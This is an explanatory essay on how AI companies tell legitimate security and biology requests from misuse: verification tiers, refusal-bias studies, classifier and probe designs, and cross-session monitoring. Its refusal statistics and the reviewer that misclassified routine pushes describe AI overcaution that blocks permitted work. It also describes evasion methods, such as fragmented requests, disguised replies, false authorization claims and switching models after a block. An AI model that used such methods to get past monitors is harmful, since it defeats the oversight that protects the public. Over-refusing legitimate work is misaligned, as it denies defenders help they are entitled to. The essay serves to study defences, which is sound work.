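Other measures of popularity are harder to fake. The repositories with star campaigns rarely had much discussion or many proposed code changes, and 84% of them were active for less than ten days. Some were linked to published software packages, but 70% of those 738 packages had no other open-source package depending on them. Real use by other projects is therefore better evidence than stars. Discussion was probably better evidence in 2024 than it is today, because language models can now write thousands of plausible comments.

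A long record takes more patience to fake, but some attackers are patient enough. In the XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to this widely used compression tool for about two years, became a maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in its releases. Few attackers would wait that long to get a question past a content classifier, so years of genuine contributions are still good evidence of benign intent in most cases.

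### Ownership that the code cannot show

With an AI assistant, the issue is usually whether the user has the right to test the software. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids looking for vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission, but it allows security research on "systems you own or operate". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such policies. Anthropic adds that a block from its real-time safeguards does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

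A week later, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how that gap affected a software engineer. The engineer reports asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result. The engineer also complains that Claude won't help test whether published attacks would work against their own services.

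This is one person's account. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a German report on the case, points out that the post's author never names the Claude model involved. The post had received over 500 points on the forum Hacker News, which suggests that other developers sympathised but doesn't show how often such blocks happen.

It's also hard to say whether the classifier made a mistake by Anthropic's standards, because the post doesn't include the request that set it off. Patching is a benign use in the company's July scheme, so blocking the one-line fix would be a false positive. If Claude Code had written a working attack to prove that the flaw was real, that would count as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic blocks for the general public regardless of who owns the code.

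The engineer calls the product one that "I provably have control over", which may well be true, but the classifier wasn't given the proof. According to KIberblick, the filter can't determine whether a project belongs to the user and only detects requests that resemble an attack. Even a stolen copy would include the owner's copyright notices and the address of the original repository.

A hosting platform could provide a better signal by confirming that the user's account controls the repository. Suppose this were true of 60% of the flagged benign requests in the running example and 10% of the flagged malicious ones. Confirmation would then lower the odds of malice from 1 in 105 to about 1 in 630. But a thief who puts stolen code into a new repository controls that repository too, so the signal would soon lose its value.

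The platform's own dates are harder to forge. A committer can put any date on a commit, but can't change the platform's record of when the repository first appeared or when each change arrived. In Spence's terms, that record is close to an index. A rule that gave credit only to repositories with a year of recorded work would exclude a thief's new copy. It would also exclude every honest project less than a year old, and it wouldn't stop someone who had taken over the owner's account.

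Anthropic's policy is about systems, so even perfect proof that a user controls a repository would not settle whether a request is allowed. The maintainer of a popular web server owns the project but not the thousands of machines that run it. A flaw in the code affects all of them, and a working attack written to test the maintainer's laptop would work just as well on a stranger's. Conversely, a hospital's security team may be entitled to test the hospital's own server without having written any of the software on it. That permission depends on people and contracts, and a classifier needs verified information about the user to take it into account.

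#### Private code and where it goes

Ownership also matters for an agent's own actions. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can use an automatic reviewer to check some actions before they happen. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is meant to stop the agent from, among other things, sending private data to "untrusted destinations". An ordinary push, which uploads a developer's latest changes to a repository on a server, sends private data by design, so whether it is routine work or theft depends on who controls the destination.

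Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool, released on 9 July 2026, gave the reviewer new instructions. By this account, the reviewer then misclassified normal pushes to private repositories as data theft and routine package publishing as an attack on the software supply chain. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later.

The part about pushes needs confirmation. The release note that Vaughan quotes for version 0.144.2 says that OpenAI restored the reviewer's previous policy after "a prompting regression". The note supports the rollback but doesn't mention pushes or private repositories. Vaughan also gives no figures for how many pushes the reviewer stopped.

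Whatever happened in July, provenance should work better for this decision than for the engineer's request. The developer is usually honest, and the main danger is often indirect prompt injection by a third party. The developer's employer can list its own repositories before the agent starts work, and the reviewer can check the actual destination of each push against that list. An attacker can inject a false claim that another repository belongs to the company, but can't add that repository to the list. Developers would still have to approve pushes to new repositories by hand, and the list wouldn't stop an employee from leaking code through a repository already on it.

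## Claimed purpose and verified authorization

People often explain why they are making a request. A student might write "I am on the blue team", meaning that they defend a network against mock attackers in an exercise, or a consultant might write that a client has hired them to test its website. These are claims, because the classifier has only the sender's word for them, and a true claim looks the same as a false one until somebody checks it. A fact about the user is verified when somebody else has checked it, for example against an identity document or a company registration, and the operator has linked it to the user's account.

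### Whether to believe a claim

The argument for believing claims is that most users are honest. In the running example, the trigger flags about 105 benign requests for every malicious one. If attackers and honest users were equally likely to claim authorization, an operator who believed every claim would be right about 99% of the time.

That figure is correct, but the claim does not raise it. An operator who cleared flagged requests at random would also be right about 99% of the time. A claim should change the decision only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. They may well make it less often, because most people see no need to justify a legitimate request, while an attacker who expects suspicion has good reason to offer a justification.

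Typing a false claim also takes little effort, so claims would lose any value as a signal once attackers noticed that they worked. The hackers known as GTG-1002 posed as legitimate security testers when they used Anthropic's Claude in an espionage campaign, which the company disclosed in 2025.

### Students who explained themselves

Some language models seem to have gone further and treated claims as suspicious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every participant had permission to do the work, so the paper counts every refusal as a mistake.

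The three models in the study refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 6.6%. The team then used keywords to sort the prompts by whether they contained an offensive term, such as "exploit" or "payload", and whether they contained an authorization claim.

| Comparison | Refused | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive terms | 30.5% with | 11.2% without |
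| Authorization claims | 21.8% with | 11.6% without |
| Authorization claims, among prompts with offensive terms | 50.0% with | 28.7% without |

Students who said they had permission were refused more often, and most of the gap seems to come from the claim itself. People may be more likely to explain themselves when they ask for something sensitive, which could produce a gap even if the models ignored the claims. To test this, the team had a language model remove the claims from the prompts and leave the technical content unchanged. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, not far above the 11.6% for prompts that had never contained a claim.

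Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or models may have learned to distrust such language because people who try to trick them often use it. In either case, they say, the model fails to take authorization into account.

The second explanation might describe sensible behaviour. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the students' prompts contained a claim. If a higher share of malicious requests contain one, a claim is evidence of malice, and the models were right to become more suspicious. The study can't show whether this is the case because it includes no malicious prompts.

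Even if an unverified claim of purpose is a sign of malice today, a classifier shouldn't rely on that pattern. Attackers can omit a claim as easily as they can make one, and once they omit it, the classifier penalizes only honest people who explain themselves. An unverified claim should therefore have a weight close to zero, both as evidence of good intent and as evidence of malice.

#### How far to trust the numbers

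The 50.0% figure is the most striking but also the least reliable. The published rates imply that only about ten prompts contained both an offensive term and a claim, and that the models refused five of them. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The rewriting test is better evidence, but it also depends on a small difference of about ten refusals. The paper's appendix describes rewriting prompts that a model had refused. If the team reran only those prompts, some of the improvement would be luck, because models don't always give the same answer twice and a refused prompt can't do worse on a second attempt. In the one example the team prints, the rewrite also changed "a cybersecurity competition try-out" to "a cybersecurity challenge", so it still gave a harmless purpose, but in vaguer words.

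The keyword labels are rough too. The list of authorization claims includes "our network", "our system" and "defender". A student can write "our network" without claiming permission, and Defender is Microsoft's antivirus program, which anyone securing Windows computers has good reason to mention.

The team also detected refusals using text patterns, including "could be used for". A helpful answer that included a warning could therefore count as a refusal. When three authors checked 200 responses by hand, they disagreed with the automatic label on 40. The reported percentages imply that, in their judgement, 35 of the 100 responses labelled as refusals were not refusals. Such mislabelling may have inflated the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis, because answers about malware naturally contain warnings.

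All three models date from 2024, and the refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate content classifiers. A classifier can be trained on different examples, so it may not behave the same way. But the second stage of Fable 5's safeguards is itself a language model, so the same test is worth running on it.

### Judging the request without the reason

If claims deserve almost no weight, a classifier could ignore them and judge only the requested task. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach. Most of the team works at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the research.

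The paper's main example is a request to use a set of cloud credentials to collect files whose names suggest they contain passwords, then delete the logs that would show it. Three leading models, which the paper doesn't name, refused the request when it followed an openly malicious preamble. All three complied when the preamble was different, although the requested actions were identical. A single pair of prompts doesn't show how often models behave this way, but it does show a serious weakness, because an attacker only has to leave out the malicious purpose.

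The framework rates each request on five dimensions, and the raters deliberately disregard any stated intent.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the cloud request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the sender were an attacker | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | Low to moderate |
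| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such a request | Low |

The first three dimensions estimate what one answer is worth to an attacker. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and risk indicates how much harm the attack would do. Complexity matters because an attacker could probably do simple work without the model.

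The framework estimates an answer's value to defenders from how much it benefits them and how often they need it, since refusing a common request affects many more people. It also considers complexity, because a difficult answer can help defenders who lack the skill to work it out.

A developer can turn the ratings into a decision tree. The strictest of the three example policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

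The ratings capture differences that topic labels miss. The paper compares, for example, two requests for a script that runs at startup, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same category. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky and more common, because administrators often need such scripts and antivirus software would probably detect a malicious one.

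The contribution rating is also hard to manipulate with words alone. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws counts as a minimal contribution to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws is a meaningful contribution, and finding targets on the internet and running the exploits against them is close to full automation. An attacker who wants a lower rating has to ask for less help. For example, they can split the work into many small requests, which a system that rates each prompt separately can't detect.

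Linder and colleagues ignore stated intent because attackers can hide theirs and nobody can reliably infer it from the text. The fifth dimension still gives some information about intent, since a request that defenders almost never make is more likely to come from an attacker. The team considers this a weak signal. Honest administrators also do rare things, such as replacing a certificate once a year.

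The framework is so far a way to write rules. Its accuracy is unknown, with no figures for precision or recall, because the team did not build a classifier that assigns the ratings automatically. The experts developed the framework by looking for pairs of prompts that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, then adding dimensions to separate them. They rated the prompts by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example about how many years of experience a task required.

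### When the content is identical

A more basic objection is that the same content can be lawful from a maintainer and criminal from a thief, so any rule based only on content must allow both or block both.

Companies' rules also depend on facts outside the text. OpenAI prohibits dual-use security work done with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, so rating the requested work cannot show whether someone broke that rule.

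The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who hid both their location and the purpose of their work. Such cases are hard to detect because each request can look legitimate.

Linder and colleagues accept part of this objection. They suggest that future policies could give verified users more permissive access, with checks ranging from basic registration to full proof of identity. The five ratings would then indicate how much is at stake, and the verification level would determine how much access the user gets.

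### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic was already doing something like this by hand in 2025, when it exempted some users from certain classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy and security practices. In April 2026 it gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, so defenders need another way to do it.

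Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of the new scheme.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens up | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
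| Main evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Business verification, proof of a genuine testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must confirm that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and restrict outbound network traffic. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

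Applicants for Red Team Access qualify mostly with evidence that honest work produces anyway, which Spence's model suggests is hard for an impostor to copy. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

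These checks establish who the user is, but not that a particular client has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic relies on the organisation for that. An in-house team, for example, has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is still a claim, but it carries more weight than an anonymous sentence in a prompt because it comes from a named company that can lose its access.

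Everyone in the programme must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work.

#### What the account changes

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model plans and carries out a multi-stage attack. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each tier of safeguards. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

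In Linder and colleagues' experiment, models changed their answer when the preamble changed, whereas here the challenges stayed the same and the result depended on the account's verified status.

The test contains attacks but no ordinary defensive work, so it can't show how many false positives Defense Access removes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. Verification has replaced the classifier for this kind of work, so much depends on checking Red Team applicants properly. Anthropic still blocks certain actions for Red Team users, such as deploying ransomware.

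In the running example, suppose that 40% of the flagged benign requests come from verified accounts, but only 1% of the flagged malicious ones do. Clearing the verified accounts would spare about 4,000 benign requests and let through about one more attack. That is an excellent trade for most security work, but it could still be a bad one for weapons that might kill thousands.

Verification would help verified users a lot, but precision would rise only from 0.94% to 1.5% because about 6,000 honest requests from unverified accounts would still be blocked.

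### Biology and OpenAI

The Cyber Verification Program leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place, so biologists need separate approval. In September 2026 the company announced a Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026), it gives specialists adjusted safeguards for drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing. Anthropic apparently described the same programme when it announced Fable 5.1 that month, saying it had developed a biology access programme with the US government. The programme gives access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities, and the company expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

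OpenAI started earlier in cybersecurity. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February because previous restrictions had hindered legitimate work. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was initially giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

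OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the effect of verification with two requests. When asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, GPT-5.5 wrote it for verified users but blocked the request or offered a safer alternative to ordinary users. When asked to try the exploit on a live server, GPT-5.5 declined even for verified users, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, went ahead. The prompt contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack that server, so the permission had to come from the vetting. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

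OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI reduces refusals on those models only for Red users. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to individuals and includes Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher may therefore now get more from Anthropic, which began with about 40 organisations.

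### Stated malice still counts

All three of Anthropic's tiers prohibit "any request with stated malicious intent", so stating a malicious purpose counts against even a fully vetted user. Claiming a good purpose does not clear a user who hasn't been vetted.

As in the monotone malware detectors, a statement of purpose may raise the score but never lower it. Benign and malicious purposes are equally easy to claim, but attackers gain from falsely claiming to be honest, while hardly anyone gains from falsely claiming to be malicious. A classifier that blocks people who announce a crime will catch only careless attackers, because the others will leave the announcement out. It will also block few honest users, so the rule is worth having even if it seldom applies.

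By this standard, the three models in Linder and colleagues' example were right to refuse the openly malicious version, but they were wrong to treat the lack of stated malicious intent as a reason to help.

The rule is awkward to apply when a red team legitimately asks a model to imitate a criminal gang, because the request may describe malicious aims that nobody in the conversation has. The classifier has to distinguish the user's own intentions from a character's, and attackers can present their own plans as role-play. A verified Red Team account is therefore a better reason to accept such a request than the role-play is.

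### The case against verification

#### Delay

An organisation usually discovers it needs malware analysis after someone has already broken in. Two days is then a long time to wait for Defense Access, and Anthropic says Red Team reviews currently take longer than the two-week target because of high demand. In July, Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open model.

Governments can wait much longer for access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic first indicated that it would. The two sides had to negotiate the scope of that access, and the White House restricted foreign use of the model in the meantime. The agency's access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1.

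Organisations can apply to the programme before an emergency, which suits a bank with a permanent security team but is less helpful for a small charity that has never heard of it. Anthropic also gives Red Team applicants Defense Access during the review if they qualify for it, and anyone can use its ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts.

#### Privacy

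Verification also requires people who are careful with information for a living to disclose some of it. A researcher has to hand over a passport or similar document, and a security firm has to let an AI company retain prompts that may describe its clients' weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, through a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That should satisfy many large companies, but an independent researcher on a personal plan is unlikely to qualify.

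Keeping some record of what users do seems unavoidable for the higher tiers. Anthropic's test blocked no requests from Red Team users, so the company can hardly detect misuse in that tier without such a record.

#### Exclusion

Defense Access is open to open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers, and OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists open-source security teams among its first participants. Both companies have tried to include small defenders.

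Applicants still face barriers to access. Both companies require individuals to have a paid plan. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, whose owners had to reapply with no guarantee of success.

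Even an honest student who wants to learn penetration testing at home can't get the Red tier from either company. A university could apply to Anthropic on behalf of a team. An established person can also sometimes vouch for others. For example, under a separate plan for scientists, Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its researchers. An operator could similarly let teachers vouch for their students, but it would then depend on the teachers' judgement.

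Exclusion could also get worse as verification spreads. In the running example, the odds that a flagged request from an unverified account is malicious rise from 1 in 105 to about 1 in 64 once 40% of the flagged benign requests come from verified accounts, and would reach about 1 in 11 if 90% did. The remaining unverified users would be no less honest than before, but there would be fewer of them and almost as many attackers, so an operator would have good reason to treat unverified accounts more strictly.

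#### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is valuable to a thief because, like a software publisher's signing key, it carries the owner's good reputation. OpenAI has responded by making the account harder to steal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check combined with a login key stored on a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* adds that OpenAI arranged special prices for the keys, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

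Programs that connect to Anthropic's models identify themselves with a secret string. To limit how long a stolen string remains useful, Anthropic currently requires Defense Access users to replace theirs at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the company will stop accepting long-lived strings at that tier.

An attacker can also use a legitimate organisation's access without stealing it. In the biology case that Tom's Guide describes, some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life-sciences researchers, which made it harder to see who was asking. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme addresses this by forbidding members to serve customers without separate approval. An approved firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf, but the customer may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

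These checks don't stop an approved tester from attacking a system outside their contract. The tester has a verified identity and employer and a physical key, and the request looks like the ones they send every day. Anthropic can detect this misuse only by monitoring what people do after it approves them.

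## The whole conversation and the account's history

A classifier that reads requests one at a time is unlikely to catch a verified tester who goes outside their contract. It can do better by also reading the model's replies, and better still by comparing an account's activity across sessions.

| View | What it can reveal | Who produces the evidence | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message | The task and any stated purpose | The sender | Whether the model helped |
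| The exchange of request and reply | The help the model gave | The sender and the model | Who the sender is and what they do elsewhere |
| Activity across sessions | How tasks add up, sudden changes in behaviour, links between accounts | The sender, the model and the operator's own records | What the sender does on other companies' services, and often why |

Attackers control a smaller share of the evidence when a classifier examines the whole conversation and the account's history. They choose every word of their own messages, but they can only influence the model's replies, and they can't edit the operator's record of when an account was active or which network it used. They can still put misleading entries in that record, for instance by connecting through a server in another country.

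### What the reply shows

A classifier that sees the reply as well as the request can check what the answer contains instead of predicting it. If the reply contains working ransomware, the sender's claim to be on a defensive security team makes no difference. The reply can also clear an honest user. For example, someone who asks for a ransomware recovery plan gets an answer about backups.

A reply can mislead a classifier that reads it alone. Anthropic used to check prompts with one classifier and replies with another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of replies that call chemical reagents "food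 flavorings". Such a reply looks harmless without the prompt in which the attacker set up the code.

Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that scrambled requests and replies, and to 49% under another. Attackers therefore lose some quality when they make a reply look harmless, while honest users lose none, as Spence's model requires of a good signal. But the second attack lowered the score much less than the first, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance even less.

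### A probe and an exchange classifier

Anthropic's answer was the exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through. Running a second language model over all traffic is expensive, however. Like Fable 5's later safeguards, the system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 does so only for suspicious exchanges:

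1. While Claude writes, a probe reads its internal activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.
2. The system averages the score over recent tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so that a single odd word can't set it off.
3. If the averaged score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as an exchange classifier.
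4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the total is too high:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is on the log-odds scale, where zero means that harm is as likely as not.

The team tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The probe can be oversensitive because users never notice most of its mistakes.

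Each of the probe's training examples had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify unfinished exchanges. If two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. So the team gave most weight to the tokens that the probe rated most likely to be harmful. This let the probe rate the opening as harmless until something harmful appeared, and the weighting heavily penalised confident false alarms.

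The two scores are worth combining because the probe and the exchange classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from attack tests, the probe and a Haiku-based classifier together stopped more attacks than a more expensive pair of language-model classifiers. The two language models agreed more closely, so the second added less new evidence. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

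#### How much of the improvement came from context

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four versions of the system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

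| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

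Anthropic mainly compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for its first version in 2025. Most of that drop was unrelated to context, since the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it with separate classifiers.

The second row comes closest to isolating the effect of context. Replacing the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier roughly halved both the refusal rate and the rate of vulnerabilities. The later changes mainly saved money. The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone and about a twenty-ninth as much as the old design, though it refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier.

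Even the second row doesn't isolate the effect of context. The old reply classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the gain may have come from using a more capable model. The counts are also small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen by chance about one time in four. All three newer systems read the reply in context, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. A gap that large would happen by chance only about one time in 20, but the later systems also used newer classifier models, and the team changed some of the test questions. Context probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

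Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that extracts detailed answers to all eight questions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the paid testers had found none in the third system either, and experts outside the programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

In the running example, a classifier that flagged 0.05% of a million requests would flag 500. If these included all 100 malicious requests, precision would be 20%, far better than the trigger's 0.94%. But the 0.05% applies only to the narrow set of weapons topics this system covers. Fable 5's safeguards also cover hacking and a much wider range of biology, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* estimates that they fire on about 5% of use, a hundred times as often. Most of the difference probably comes from how much Anthropic chose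 to block.

The exchange also can't separate the maintainer from the thief, because both get the same reply.

### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic also has Claude review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each reply for Claude to assess how safe the conversation was. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The review takes little computation because Claude has just processed the whole conversation.

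On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both systems missed. Self-assessment has been running since June, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

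A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a system that blocks people, but Business Today reports that self-assessment only flags conversations for later investigation, while other safeguards handle blocking. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in 10,000, fewer than 1% of self-assessment's flags would be correct, as with the trigger in the running example. Reviewers could hardly read all the flagged conversations, so the priority score is essential.

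The reviewer is the same model that just answered the request. An attacker's story that led Claude to help may also lead it to judge that the help was harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss misuse, particularly when people try to evade it.

### When every request looks harmless

Even a classifier that reads a complete conversation will miss some attacks, because no single conversation contains enough of the plan. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. A purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, apparently to get controlled goods to Russian defence customers.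 Anthropic found this hard to detect because the individual requests looked ordinary.

The operator of a network of dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. The apps claimed that everyone on them was human. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges for messages. The scale was a sign of fraud, though, because few honest users run thousands of characters at once.

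Weak evidence can become strong as it accumulates. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and each of its requests has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If twenty such requests are independent, their combined ratio is about 3,300, which brings the odds of malice to about 1 to 3. In practice the evidence from these requests overlaps, since a student building a model rocket also asks twenty questions about rockets. A monitoring system has to look for combinations that honest projects seldom contain, such as guidance software together with an effort to hide what it will steer.

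Anthropic was already looking for patterns across conversations before it introduced self-assessment. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) mentions two methods for analysing large volumes of conversations, one of which summarises them in layers so that investigators don't have to read each one.

#### What an account's history is worth

Knowing who sent a conversation can explain why it was flagged when the text alone can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later searched those chats with Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack tests, so these two sources accounted for 95% of the flags. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

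These figures cover contractors and employees, so they don't show how common misuse is among the public. The reliability of the label "attack test" also depends on who could get such a job. Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a role testing the safeguards would have given that person the access.

An ordinary customer's clean history is weaker evidence than a known employer, because anyone can pay for a subscription and ask for recipes for a few months. Attackers can also escape a bad history by opening new accounts. After Anthropic banned one network of accounts in May, the network's operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

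An account's history also may not be the history of one person. The Yemeni group ran several instances of Claude at once, treating the instances like members of an engineering team. In another case, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. Judging that account by its history would mean judging each customer by what the others had asked.

A sudden change can be more informative than a long record. If an accounting firm's API key starts sending requests about breaking into other companies at three in the morning, the firm's good record is no reason to trust them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so an operator has to watch for abnormal behaviour over a longer period.

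### Monitoring data the customer keeps

Comparing sessions requires storing them. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it retain their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Many banks, hospitals and law firms understood the argument but couldn't easily accept the requirement, because strict rules govern who may see their records.

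Anthropic tries to satisfy both sides with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the service mentioned earlier. Customers can store their own data and hold the encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of their traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Any flags go to the customer's own security staff.

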